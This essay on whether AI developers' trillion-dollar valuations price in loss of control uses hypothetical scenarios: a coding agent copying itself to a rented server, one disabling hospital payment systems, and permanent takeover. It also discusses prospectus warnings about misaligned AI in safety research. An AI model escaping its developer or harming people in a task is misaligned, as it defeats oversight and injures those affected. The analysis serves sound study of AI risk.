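# Do AI company valuations assume that their systems stay controllable?

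## What it would mean for a valuation to assume control

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation above a trillion dollars. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and is seeking a valuation above a trillion dollars. Some of these companies warn that AI could escape human control. Someone who buys a share today pays for profits that may take decades to arrive. This raises the question of whether the price assumes that the developers will still control their systems by then.

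Anthropic is the clearest case. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the prospectus, the part of the filing meant for buyers, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put this at the top of the risks facing shareholders. As late as November 17, Anthropic was proposing to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million shares at $83. Orders had by then reached close to seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at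 $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. The warning did not stop the sale or keep the price within the proposed range. Buyers may have thought the danger was remote, thought it would not fall on them, or not considered it at all.

### Three grades of loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer intends and the developer cannot promptly correct or stop it. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice until an engineer patches it the same afternoon, it has misbehaved, but the developer has not lost control. Control is different from alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Good alignment is one way to keep control. A developer can also control a system with poor aims through close monitoring and a working off switch, as long as these work.

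The events that fit this definition range from a nuisance to human extinction, and they affect shareholders very differently, so it helps to sort them into three grades.

In a contained incident, the developer loses control for a while, regains it and pays for the damage. Suppose a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks on its own, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for two days before engineers find it. The company pays for the clean-up and may lose some customers, but it keeps earning money.

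A serious failure does enough harm that governments, courts or customers act against the company. Suppose the same agent disables the payment systems of several hospitals. A regulator orders the model off the market, the hospitals sue, and a legislature passes rules that slow every later release, perhaps at rival developers too. Shareholders could lose most or all of their money, but they survive, and courts and stock exchanges keep operating.

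A loss of control is irreversible if nobody ever regains it. Either people do not survive, or they survive but the company's owners no longer direct the system, and whatever it produces goes where the system sends it.

The grades differ in how much of the owner's claim is left afterwards. The same technical fault could lead to any of the three, depending on how fast the developer notices it and what the system can reach in the meantime.

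### What a share is a claim on

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to part of what is left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders, taxes and anyone who wins damages against it. Shareholders get their money through dividends or share buybacks, or by selling their shares to someone who expects to receive those payments later. At Anthropic, the payments that come before shareholders are large. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, put the company's commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion.

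Cash that arrives later is worth less today. Investors convert it with a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now, and $100 due in thirty years about $6. The sum of all such converted amounts is the present value of the share:

P = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here P is the price, r is the discount rate, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the amounts of cash investors expect in each year. The expected cash is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. If a share is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing next year, the expected cash for that year is $50.

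Because of that averaging, it is hard to infer from a share price how likely investors think a loss of control is. An investor who is sure that Anthropic will keep control, and who thinks its future cash is worth $83 a share, will pay $83. So will an investor who thinks the cash would be worth $166 a share if control lasts and nothing if it fails, and who gives each outcome even odds.

The formula also shows that nearly all of Anthropic's value lies in future years, when its systems will presumably be far more capable than they are now. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. To justify a value of $1.3 trillion at a 10% discount rate without any growth, it would have to pay its owners $130 billion every year forever, nearly twice what it now takes in each year before expenses. Its current profits are no guide to that value.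 Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, most of it an effect of how the company accounts for its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, set that sort of loss aside and counted a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half.

Limited liability also affects what a share is worth, because an investor who paid $83 can lose no more than $83. If a serious failure did $5 trillion of harm, the victims could pursue the company's assets and insurance but could not collect the rest from shareholders. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and the November share sales added nearly $118 billion before fees. Those assets are still a small fraction of what a very large accident might cost, and the victims would share them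 with the company's other creditors.

### What the companies are worth

In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Its IPO, which closed on November 20, sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the IPO price in a private sale. Several of them sell chips or computing capacity to AI developers and stand to gain from Anthropic's spending as well as from its shares, so their purchase is weaker evidence of what they think the shares are worth.

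Reports of Anthropic's valuation around its IPO differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Dina and Oreskovic put it at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed above that price on the first day of trading, at $97.17, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gave roughly $1.75 trillion for the same close.

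The gap comes from how the shares are counted. One method multiplies the price by the number of shares that exist. Singh's count from the prospectus, about 13.09 billion, assumes the smaller offering, and the 302 million extra shares the company later sold bring it to about 13.4 billion. The fully diluted method also counts options, stock promised to employees and other securities that could become shares later. The reported $1.49 trillion at $83 a share implies a total of about 18 billion shares.

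| Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $78, top of the proposed range | $1.02 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| $83, offer price | about $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97.17, first-day close | about $1.30 trillion | about $1.75 trillion |

The same split explains two headlines from November 10, when Anthropic published its price range. Chapman (2026), in *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion*, used the fully diluted share count and the middle of the range. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, used existing shares and the top of the range. Chapman's $1.3 trillion therefore matches Bhuiyan's by coincidence.

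The fully diluted figure is closer to what a new buyer should use, since every option that turns into a share reduces the percentage of the company that everyone else owns. It overstates the total somewhat, because option holders usually pay to convert and some employees leave before their shares vest. Both figures also value the whole company at a price set on a small part of it, since the public bought only about 8% of the existing shares in the IPO.

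SpaceX is worth more, but its price is harder to interpret because its shares cover both a rocket business and an AI developer, xAI, which has no separate observable price. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Chapman, said Anthropic's was the first market price for an American frontier developer "uncluttered by an ad business or a rocket business". SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Oreskovic, and ended its first day at $2.1 trillion. It raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion including the extra shares its bankers sold. By the time of Anthropic's debut, its valuation had fallen to about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News.

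OpenAI has no market price. In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Interest fell short, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports a revised aim of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has not completed that round, so $1.25 trillion is the valuation it is asking for, which no buyer has yet confirmed.

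### Three meanings of "silently assume control"

The claim that these valuations implicitly assume control could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Saying that a valuation assumes control could mean that the company's future cash depends on control. This can be true even if no investor has ever considered it, just as a ski resort's profits depend on snow whether or not its shareholders think about snow. Anthropic's founders write something close to this in their letter to investors, where they attach the condition "If managed well" to AI's benefits to science, growth and medicine. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 suggests a closer dependence. In his account, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there.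 If he is right, the plan that is supposed to produce the cash also gives more and more of the company's central work to the systems it must control.

A valuation can depend on control to different degrees. A contained incident would leave most of the expected cash flows intact, and SpaceX could still sell rocket launches after a serious failure at xAI. Only an irreversible loss of control threatens every line of business at once, and even then, if people survive, it is debatable what the owners would still collect, if anything.

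A second possible meaning is that investors believe control is close to certain. This describes a fund manager who read the warning and put the chance of losing control at one in a thousand. Loosely, it also describes a buyer who never formed a view and pictured the business carrying on, and "silently" suits that buyer better. News coverage of the price is weak evidence of what buyers were thinking, since reporters choose what to write about and large investors do not publish their reasoning. Chapman and Sorace both set the valuation against worries about debt and the cost of AI, and ABC News mentioned public unease about the technology's risks only after market volatility and fears of a bubble. Anthropic complicated matters further by asking buyers, in a line of the prospectus that Dina picked out, not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms". Anyone who took this seriously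 may have paid for something besides expected cash.

The last possible meaning is that the price leaves out the risk, even if investors think the risk is large. This can happen because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares in a serious failure, so the price leaves out any further harm to other people. It may also happen because the failure would leave no payoffs to compare. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond gains nothing by choosing the bond if nobody would be left to collect on either in the outcome they fear.

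One of the three can be true of an investor when the others are not. Imagine someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years and who buys at $83 anyway. She agrees that the cash depends on control but doesn't believe that control is near certain, and the price she pays may leave out most of the risk she fears. If most buyers are like her, a valuation of $1.3 trillion is no reason to think these systems are safe. If buyers have instead looked hard at the danger and found it small, the valuation reflects their considered judgement, backed with a great deal of money, that the developers will stay in control.

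## Where control enters the arithmetic of a valuation

An investor who looked hard at the danger could put it into her valuation by taking the same weighted average over what the company would be worth under each outcome:

V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃

V₁ is the company's value if it keeps control of its systems, V₂ is its value after a serious failure, and V₃ is its value after an irreversible loss of control. The probabilities of these three outcomes, p₁, p₂ and p₃, add up to 1. Contained incidents count as a running cost in V₁, since the company pays for them and continues operating.

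Suppose she thinks Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion with control, $300 billion after a serious failure and nothing after an irreversible loss, and gives these outcomes probabilities of 85%, 12% and 3%. Her valuation is then about $1.3 trillion, roughly what the existing shares were worth at the end of the first day. Another investor thinks the company would be worth $2.1 trillion with control, $150 billion after a serious failure and nothing after an irreversible loss, and gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. His valuation is also about $1.3 trillion. They would pay about the same price, although he thinks an irreversible loss is more than three times as likely as she does.

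The sum doesn't account for when a loss of control might happen. One next year would destroy nearly all of a company's future cash, while one in 2060 would come after decades of payments. Developers also face the danger repeatedly because they keep releasing stronger models.

### Adding a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a company pays out cash at a rate of C a year, growing at a yearly rate g, and that all payments stop for good if it loses control. After t years the payment would have grown to C·e^(gt). The chance that the company is still in control by then is e^(−ht), where h is the hazard rate. At 1% a year, that chance is about 90% after ten years and 74% after thirty. Discounting at the rate r multiplies the payment by e^(−rt). The value of the company is the total over all future years:

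V = ∫₀^∞ C·e^(gt)·e^(−ht)·e^(−rt) dt = C / (r + h − g)

The hazard rate has the same effect as a higher discount rate. An investor who sees a 1% yearly chance of losing everything values the company as if she required an extra percentage point of annual return. The formula works only if r + h is larger than g, because otherwise the total grows without limit. Analysts therefore apply the formula to a company's mature years and forecast the fast early growth separately.

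If r is 10% and g is 6%, the gap is 4 points, and with no hazard the company is worth 25 times its yearly cash. Phalippou, a finance academic, uses the same multiple as an illustration in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026) and calculates that a $1.4 trillion valuation would need about $56 billion of net profit a year. If profit stays at $56 billion, a hazard of 1% a year cuts the multiple to 20 and the valuation to $1.12 trillion. A hazard of 2% cuts the multiple to about 16.7 and the valuation to about $930 billion.

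The effect is smaller when the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate is wider, because distant years then contribute less to the total. In *Anthropic*, a research note for the investment data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) used a 12% discount rate and 3% growth, a gap of 9 points.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of the event within 30 years | Multiple at a 4-point gap | Multiple at a 9-point gap |
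|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 22.2 (−11%) | 10.5 (−5%) |
| 1% | 26% | 20 (−20%) | 10 (−10%) |
| 2% | 45% | 16.7 (−33%) | 9.1 (−18%) |
| 5% | 78% | 11.1 (−56%) | 7.1 (−36%) |

The table understates the damage for a company whose large profits are still to come, because the company also has to get through the years before it earns them. Rolfes calculated that the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) in 2030. With a 2% annual hazard, the chance of getting through those four years is about 92%. Applying both that probability and the table's 18% cut reduces $965 billion to about $730 billion.

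Many failures would destroy only part of the company's value. If a fraction s remains, the term h in the formula becomes h(1 − s), so a 4% yearly chance of a serious failure that halves the value lowers the valuation as much as a 2% yearly chance of losing everything. Small incidents also add up. If they happen every two years on average and each costs 1% of the company's value, the multiple falls from 25 to about 22.

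A one-time risk can be valued without a hazard rate. Suppose a model due next spring has a 10% chance of escaping for good, which would make the shares worthless, and the danger is over if it doesn't escape. Today's value is 10% lower than it would be without that risk, whatever r and g are. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, so investors could change their minds about a risk of that size and the price move would look like a reaction to an ordinary day's news.

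### Why the price does not reveal the probability

Outsiders can't observe the r, g or h an investor has in mind, and they can't work out all three from the price, which gives only one equation. A buyer who pays 20 times yearly cash may be assuming a gap of 5 points between r and g and no hazard, or a gap of 3 points and a hazard of 2%.

Estimates of r and g are too rough for an outsider to subtract them and treat the remainder as the hazard. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion with a discount rate of 9.74%, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his work. That is 2.26 points below the 12% in Rolfes's note. (Damodaran's rate is a cost of capital, which blends the returns that shareholders and lenders require, and Rolfes's is for shareholders alone, but that explains little of the gap if a company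 has little debt.) A hazard of 2.26% a year would have the same effect on value as the gap between the two rates, and it would mean about even odds of losing everything within thirty years. Two analysts can differ by that much on an ordinary input without either having thought about control.

The growth assumption causes the same difficulty. Phalippou jokes that whether a forecaster arrives at $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether they assume perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. He is exaggerating, but when the discount rate is 4 points above the growth rate, an extra half point of growth raises the multiple from 25 to 28.6, which is a larger change than a half-point hazard causes.

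Growth and danger may also rise together. Suppose investors learn that AI systems have become much better at designing their successors. They might raise both their growth forecast and their hazard rate by one point. The two changes would cancel out, leaving the multiple at 25 and the share price unchanged, even though the chance of losing everything within thirty years would have risen from zero to 26%.

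### Amodei's 10% to 25%

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The estimate is about AI in general, including systems that rivals build, and Nolan gives no date for it.

Without a date, the number could mean almost anything for the share price. If the event came at a known time T, it would take away only the cash due after T. With a steady gap between r and g, that cash makes up a fraction e^(−(r−g)T) of today's value. At a 4-point gap, 67% of the value comes from cash more than ten years away, and 30% from cash more than thirty years away. Multiplying by the probability gives the loss:

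| When the event would come | 10% chance, 4-point gap | 25% chance, 4-point gap | 25% chance, 9-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −10% | −25% | −25% |
| In ten years | −6.7% | −17% | −10% |
| In thirty years | −3.0% | −7.5% | −1.7% |

The price would have to fall by about 15% to cancel out Anthropic's first-day gain. At a 4-point gap, a 25% chance of catastrophe would be enough to cause that fall if the catastrophe were due within about thirteen years, but a 10% chance would not be enough at any date. If the danger were instead spread evenly over thirty years and then disappeared, the 25% chance would mean a hazard of about 0.96% a year and would reduce the value by 15%, while the 10% chance would reduce it by about 6%.

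So a buyer could accept Amodei's estimate and still pay more than a trillion dollars for the company. These figures assume she treats human extinction as an ordinary loss, even though it would also destroy every other asset she could have bought. The estimate also leaves out serious failures that people would survive, which she would have to account for separately.

### Which revenues depend on control

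In the formula, control affects a developer's cash only through h, but in practice it also affects how much cash the company can earn now and how fast that cash can grow.

Valuations depend on control most directly through agents, because customers let them into their own systems. In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue came from business customers who pay by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Much of that use is coding. According to prospectus figures in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026), business users who do not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend less than $75 a month, while the heaviest 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. A coding agent has to read a company's files, change them and run commands. A customer who stopped trusting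 Claude with that access could still ask it questions, but would spend at closer to the $75 rate.

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or end the agreement with little or no notice, Kahn reports. As of June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of purchases that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion. One badly behaved agent at one bank could reduce revenue across the industry, even without harming any other customer, if other banks restricted their own agents while they waited to find out what had gone wrong.

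Anthropic also depends on Claude to make its products. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2026). The value of that work may not have grown as much as the amount of code, but if Anthropic had to stop using Claude internally, it would work much more slowly while its rivals did not. It also might not notice that it needed to stop. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that Claude increasingly does the company's research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour there could weaken the training of later models. The company would then be selling products with a fault its own checks had missed.

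Valuations depend on control most through their assumptions about future growth. Mowshowitz found that the core of the filing is a plan to have AI build better AI, and this plan supplies much of the growth, g, that a trillion-dollar valuation needs. Favaro and Clark warned that if this process arrives without adequate safeguards, people could find it much harder to keep meaningful control over AI development. If the plan succeeds, it could therefore raise both g and h, which is the case where the share price is least informative.

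Some revenue hardly depends on control. People who use a chatbot to draft letters or summarise reports need it to be useful and mostly accurate, and they check its output. That business would survive without agents, but it would not support a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

### Fixed bills and a forced halt

If a developer loses control of an AI system, or nearly does, a government could order it to withdraw a model or stop training new ones, or the company could decide to do so itself. The cost to shareholders depends heavily on which activity stops, because Anthropic has signed computing-capacity contracts that run for almost two decades.

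Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Other contracts are easier to end. In June, Rolfes described a deal with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, that either side could end with 90 days' notice.

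Fixed costs make any fall in revenue worse for the owners. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found that computing costs had come down to 48% of quarterly revenue, and Mowshowitz gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Suppose that out of every $100 of revenue, Anthropic spends $48 on computing it cannot cancel and $41 on things it can cut in proportion to sales, and keeps $11. If revenue falls 25%, to $75, the flexible costs fall to about $31, but the computing bill is still $48, and the company loses about $4. If it could cut computing in proportion too, it would still make about $8. On these figures, a 19% fall in revenue would wipe out the profit.

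Anthropic had something like $249 billion after its November share sales, if its cash had not changed much since the summer. If it had to stop selling altogether, that would cover a year of computing bills more than three times over, though it would also have staff and other costs to pay. The money would run out in a longer halt, because the computing bills due by the end of 2030 come to nearly twice the cash, excluding salaries. Suppliers might agree to take capacity back if other customers wanted it. They would be less willing after an accident that had stopped every developer at once, since nobody would then want the chips.

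If only training were halted, the damage would come more slowly. Armstrong reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, and concludes that a frontier model is an asset with a half-life of about six months. Models might hold their value longer during a halt, because customers left the older Claude models largely for newer ones from Anthropic, and many would stay if there were nothing newer. But if only Anthropic had to stop training, its customers would drift to OpenAI or Google within a few releases. If every developer had to stop, the existing models would keep their place, and Anthropic could save much of what it now spends on research. Its shareholders might then come through fairly well, as long as Anthropic could still sell its models and the growth they had paid for was only delayed.

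According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. But a buffer large enough for slow growth may be far too small if the company is ordered to stop selling.

### How analysts treat the risk

Published valuations depend mostly on growth, profit margins and the price of computing. PitchBook's scorecard for AI companies has five weighted parts: revenue quality (25%), capital efficiency, governance and the durability of competitive advantages (20% each), and independence in computing (15%). None measures safety or control. The governance score comes closest, but PitchBook bases it on matters such as founders' voting power and the company's legal form. Anthropic scored 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8.

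The scenarios in the same note run from a bear case of $180 billion to $290 billion up to a bull case of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. They differ mainly in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. New Constructs, an independent research firm, used a similar method and got an even wider range. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm worked backwards from a $2 trillion valuation and found that Anthropic would need $358 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, twice what the chipmaker Nvidia now earns. In the firm's lowest case, $144 billion, growth is slower and there is cheap open-source competition, but Anthropic still makes $89 billion of profit in 2035. ION Analytics describes a "most bearish" future in which models become a cheap commodity and businesses decide that agents are too unreliable for critical work.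 Unreliability is related to control, but in that future customers stop buying the agents without anyone having lost control of them.

Asked about control in an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes called rogue behaviour a real investment risk, "an operational risk that gets larger as agents receive more autonomy" and more access to real systems. He wanted to discuss it less as science fiction and more as a risk that reaches investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower releases and lost trust. These channels make sense for a contained incident or a serious failure, and an analyst could model each as lower revenue or higher costs. His list doesn't cover an irreversible loss of control, which would leave no customers or regulators. He also wanted to know whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what Anthropic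 can earn from its best models, so he treats control as a cost as well as a protection.

Morningstar, PitchBook's parent company, counts control among Anthropic's strengths. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026) gives Anthropic a "narrow moat", Morningstar's term for a competitive advantage likely to last about ten years, and attributes it mainly to research know-how, "recursive model development, and safety alignment training". This is a reasonable view of the next few years, since businesses prefer a supplier they trust. But it counts in Anthropic's favour both recursive model development, which could make the systems harder to control, and the training meant to keep them aligned.

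The standard valuation method makes it easy to leave out the risk of losing control. Damodaran's teaching slides put risk into the discount rate through beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the wider market. Beta is meant for ups and downs around an average. It does not lower that average to allow for a small chance that the cash stops altogether, so the cash forecast has to include that chance. For Anthropic, Damodaran set out to value "what I see as its most likely pathway", while inviting readers to choose their own. On the most likely path, a developer keeps control. A forecaster who uses only that path gets V₁ from the opening formula, and V₁ is higher than the average over all the paths.

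Many buyers consider only the next few years. According to Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, the price depended on revenue two years away. A loss of control in 2035 would not affect that forecast. Investors could account for that risk only in the multiple they apply to 2028 revenue, and they seldom break a multiple into its parts.

It is hard to find a published valuation of a frontier developer that gives loss of control its own scenario and probability. PitchBook's bear, base and bull cases don't include such a scenario, and neither do the three New Constructs cases that Dina reports. Banks and funds keep most of their models private, and some of those may include one.

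An analyst who leaves h, the hazard rate for losing control, out of the formula still assumes that it is zero, unless the discount rate already includes a margin for it. Phalippou's doubts about such valuations suggest a defence of leaving it out. He thinks the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and asks what evidence would let anyone put meaningful probabilities on Anthropic's future. An estimate of h would have less evidence behind it than any figure he complains about, because no frontier developer has yet gone through an irreversible loss of control.

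## Why share prices reveal little about extinction or takeover

Even a reliable estimate of h would not settle how much to subtract from Anthropic's price. The calculations so far multiply each loss by its probability, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every outcome. But investors value a dollar more when they need it more. A homeowner may pay $1,200 a year for fire insurance that returns $800 a year on average, because it pays out when her house has burned down.

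An asset's price therefore depends on three things in each possible outcome:

price = sum over all outcomes of (probability × need × payoff)

Need, which economists call the stochastic discount factor, is the value of an extra dollar in that outcome compared with an extra dollar today. If an investor's spending changes by a factor of x, an extra dollar becomes worth x^(−γ) times as much to her, where γ measures her risk aversion. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to her if her spending has halved and a quarter as much if it has doubled. Need is zero in an outcome where nobody is alive to spend the dollar.

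### Extinction cancels out of relative prices

Suppose one share will pay $10 in 2040 and another will pay $5, and neither will pay anything else. If investors cut their estimate of humanity's chance of reaching 2040 from 90% to 60%, both prices fall by a third, and the first share still costs twice as much as the second. More generally, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that when two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the outcomes where money still matters to someone.

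Extinction would leave all shareholders with nothing, whichever company caused it. If Claude killed everyone, owners of supermarket shares would fare no better than owners of Anthropic shares.

The proof covers only assets that pay on the same date, but real shares pay over many years. An extinction hazard lowers a company's value more if its cash arrives later. With the multiples in the earlier table, a hazard of 1% a year lowers a fast-growing company's multiple from 2.25 times a slower company's to 2.0 times. A one-point rise in interest rates would have the same effect, so investors could not tell from the two share prices which had happened.

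This also affects what an analyst should include in h. Analysts commonly build a discount rate by adding a risk premium to the yield on US government bonds. If bond investors demand extra interest because they fear extinction, the discount rate already includes that risk, and adding extinction to h would count it twice. A failure that ruins the company but leaves bondholders alive still belongs in h.

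Disasters with survivors have almost the opposite effect. In the rare-disaster theory that the economists Rietz and Barro developed, investors fear a depression or a war in which shares do badly and safe bonds keep paying. Because the bonds pay when people are poor and need the money, investors accept a low return on them and demand a high one on shares. With γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance that everyone's spending halves lowers the safe interest rate by about three percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, contrast this with extinction, which sets the return on both shares and bonds to −100% and so gives nobody a reason to pay more for bonds.

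### The argument from interest rates

If extinction makes all future money less valuable, it should show in the interest rate, which is the price of having money now instead of later. Someone who lends a dollar for a year would usually have preferred to spend it at once. She may not be alive to collect, and if she expects to be richer next year, the dollar will matter less to her when it comes back. The interest rate has to make up for all of this:

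r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate on a safe loan after inflation), ρ is impatience, and δ is the yearly hazard of extinction. The letter g now stands for the growth of what people consume, not of one company's cash as it did earlier.

Chow and colleagues base their argument on this formula, including the risk of extinction in ρ. They consider transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They define aligned AI as pushing economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI as killing everyone. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 1%, the formula gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rates of 2023. If growth is 30%, it gives 31%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum,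 real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

The argument from real interest rates is much stronger against confident forecasts of explosive growth than against a moderate risk of extinction. If everyone expected 30% growth to begin in twenty years, the thirty-year real rate would average nearly 12%, which would be obvious. But Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over thirty years, works out to a risk of only 0.35% to 0.96% a year. If every investor agreed with him, real rates would rise by at most one percentage point, which is well within their normal fluctuations.

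Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the formula with forecasts and interest rates from up to 89 countries. On average, real rates were about half a percentage point higher when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and 10% or less in most tests.

The extinction part of the argument has to rely on evidence about individuals. Baranov and Kohler found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the claim that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. But people who fear only for themselves still have heirs to save for,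 and the behavior of individual households is weak evidence about world interest rates.

### Objections to reading the rate

Critics have mostly attacked the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a version of this. If AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become, and growth would not raise rates. Nor would it if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. Uncertainty also weakens the link, because people who are unsure whether AI will enrich or impoverish them save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

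The effect of AI-driven growth on interest rates also depends on who receives the growth, and Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has found effects in both directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of the AI labour that replaces human work depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore race to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. His later model allows for differences between households, and there the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

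These objections make δ harder to detect, but they don't remove it from the formula. Chow and colleagues note that extinction risk still raises rates when new goods or comparisons with neighbours cancel the effect of growth. But if AI's economic effects push the safe rate down by a point and fear of extinction pushes it up by a point, the rate doesn't move. The US government's finances can also hide δ. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Lustig suggest that good news about AI may make government debt look safer and so lower its yield.

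Even if an economist could remove every other influence on prices and measure the remaining effect exactly, she could not tell whether investors feared extinction. In an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compare "doom" with "bliss", a future so rich that an extra dollar no longer matters to anyone. An extra dollar has no value in either case, so both have the same effect on every price. Prices would therefore be the same whether investors expected bliss or extinction with a probability of 25%.

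Interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. The thirty-year US real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used it as evidence that human-level AI was not close. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) put the rate at around 3% by August 2026, near an eighteen-year high. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would have added roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction within thirty years.

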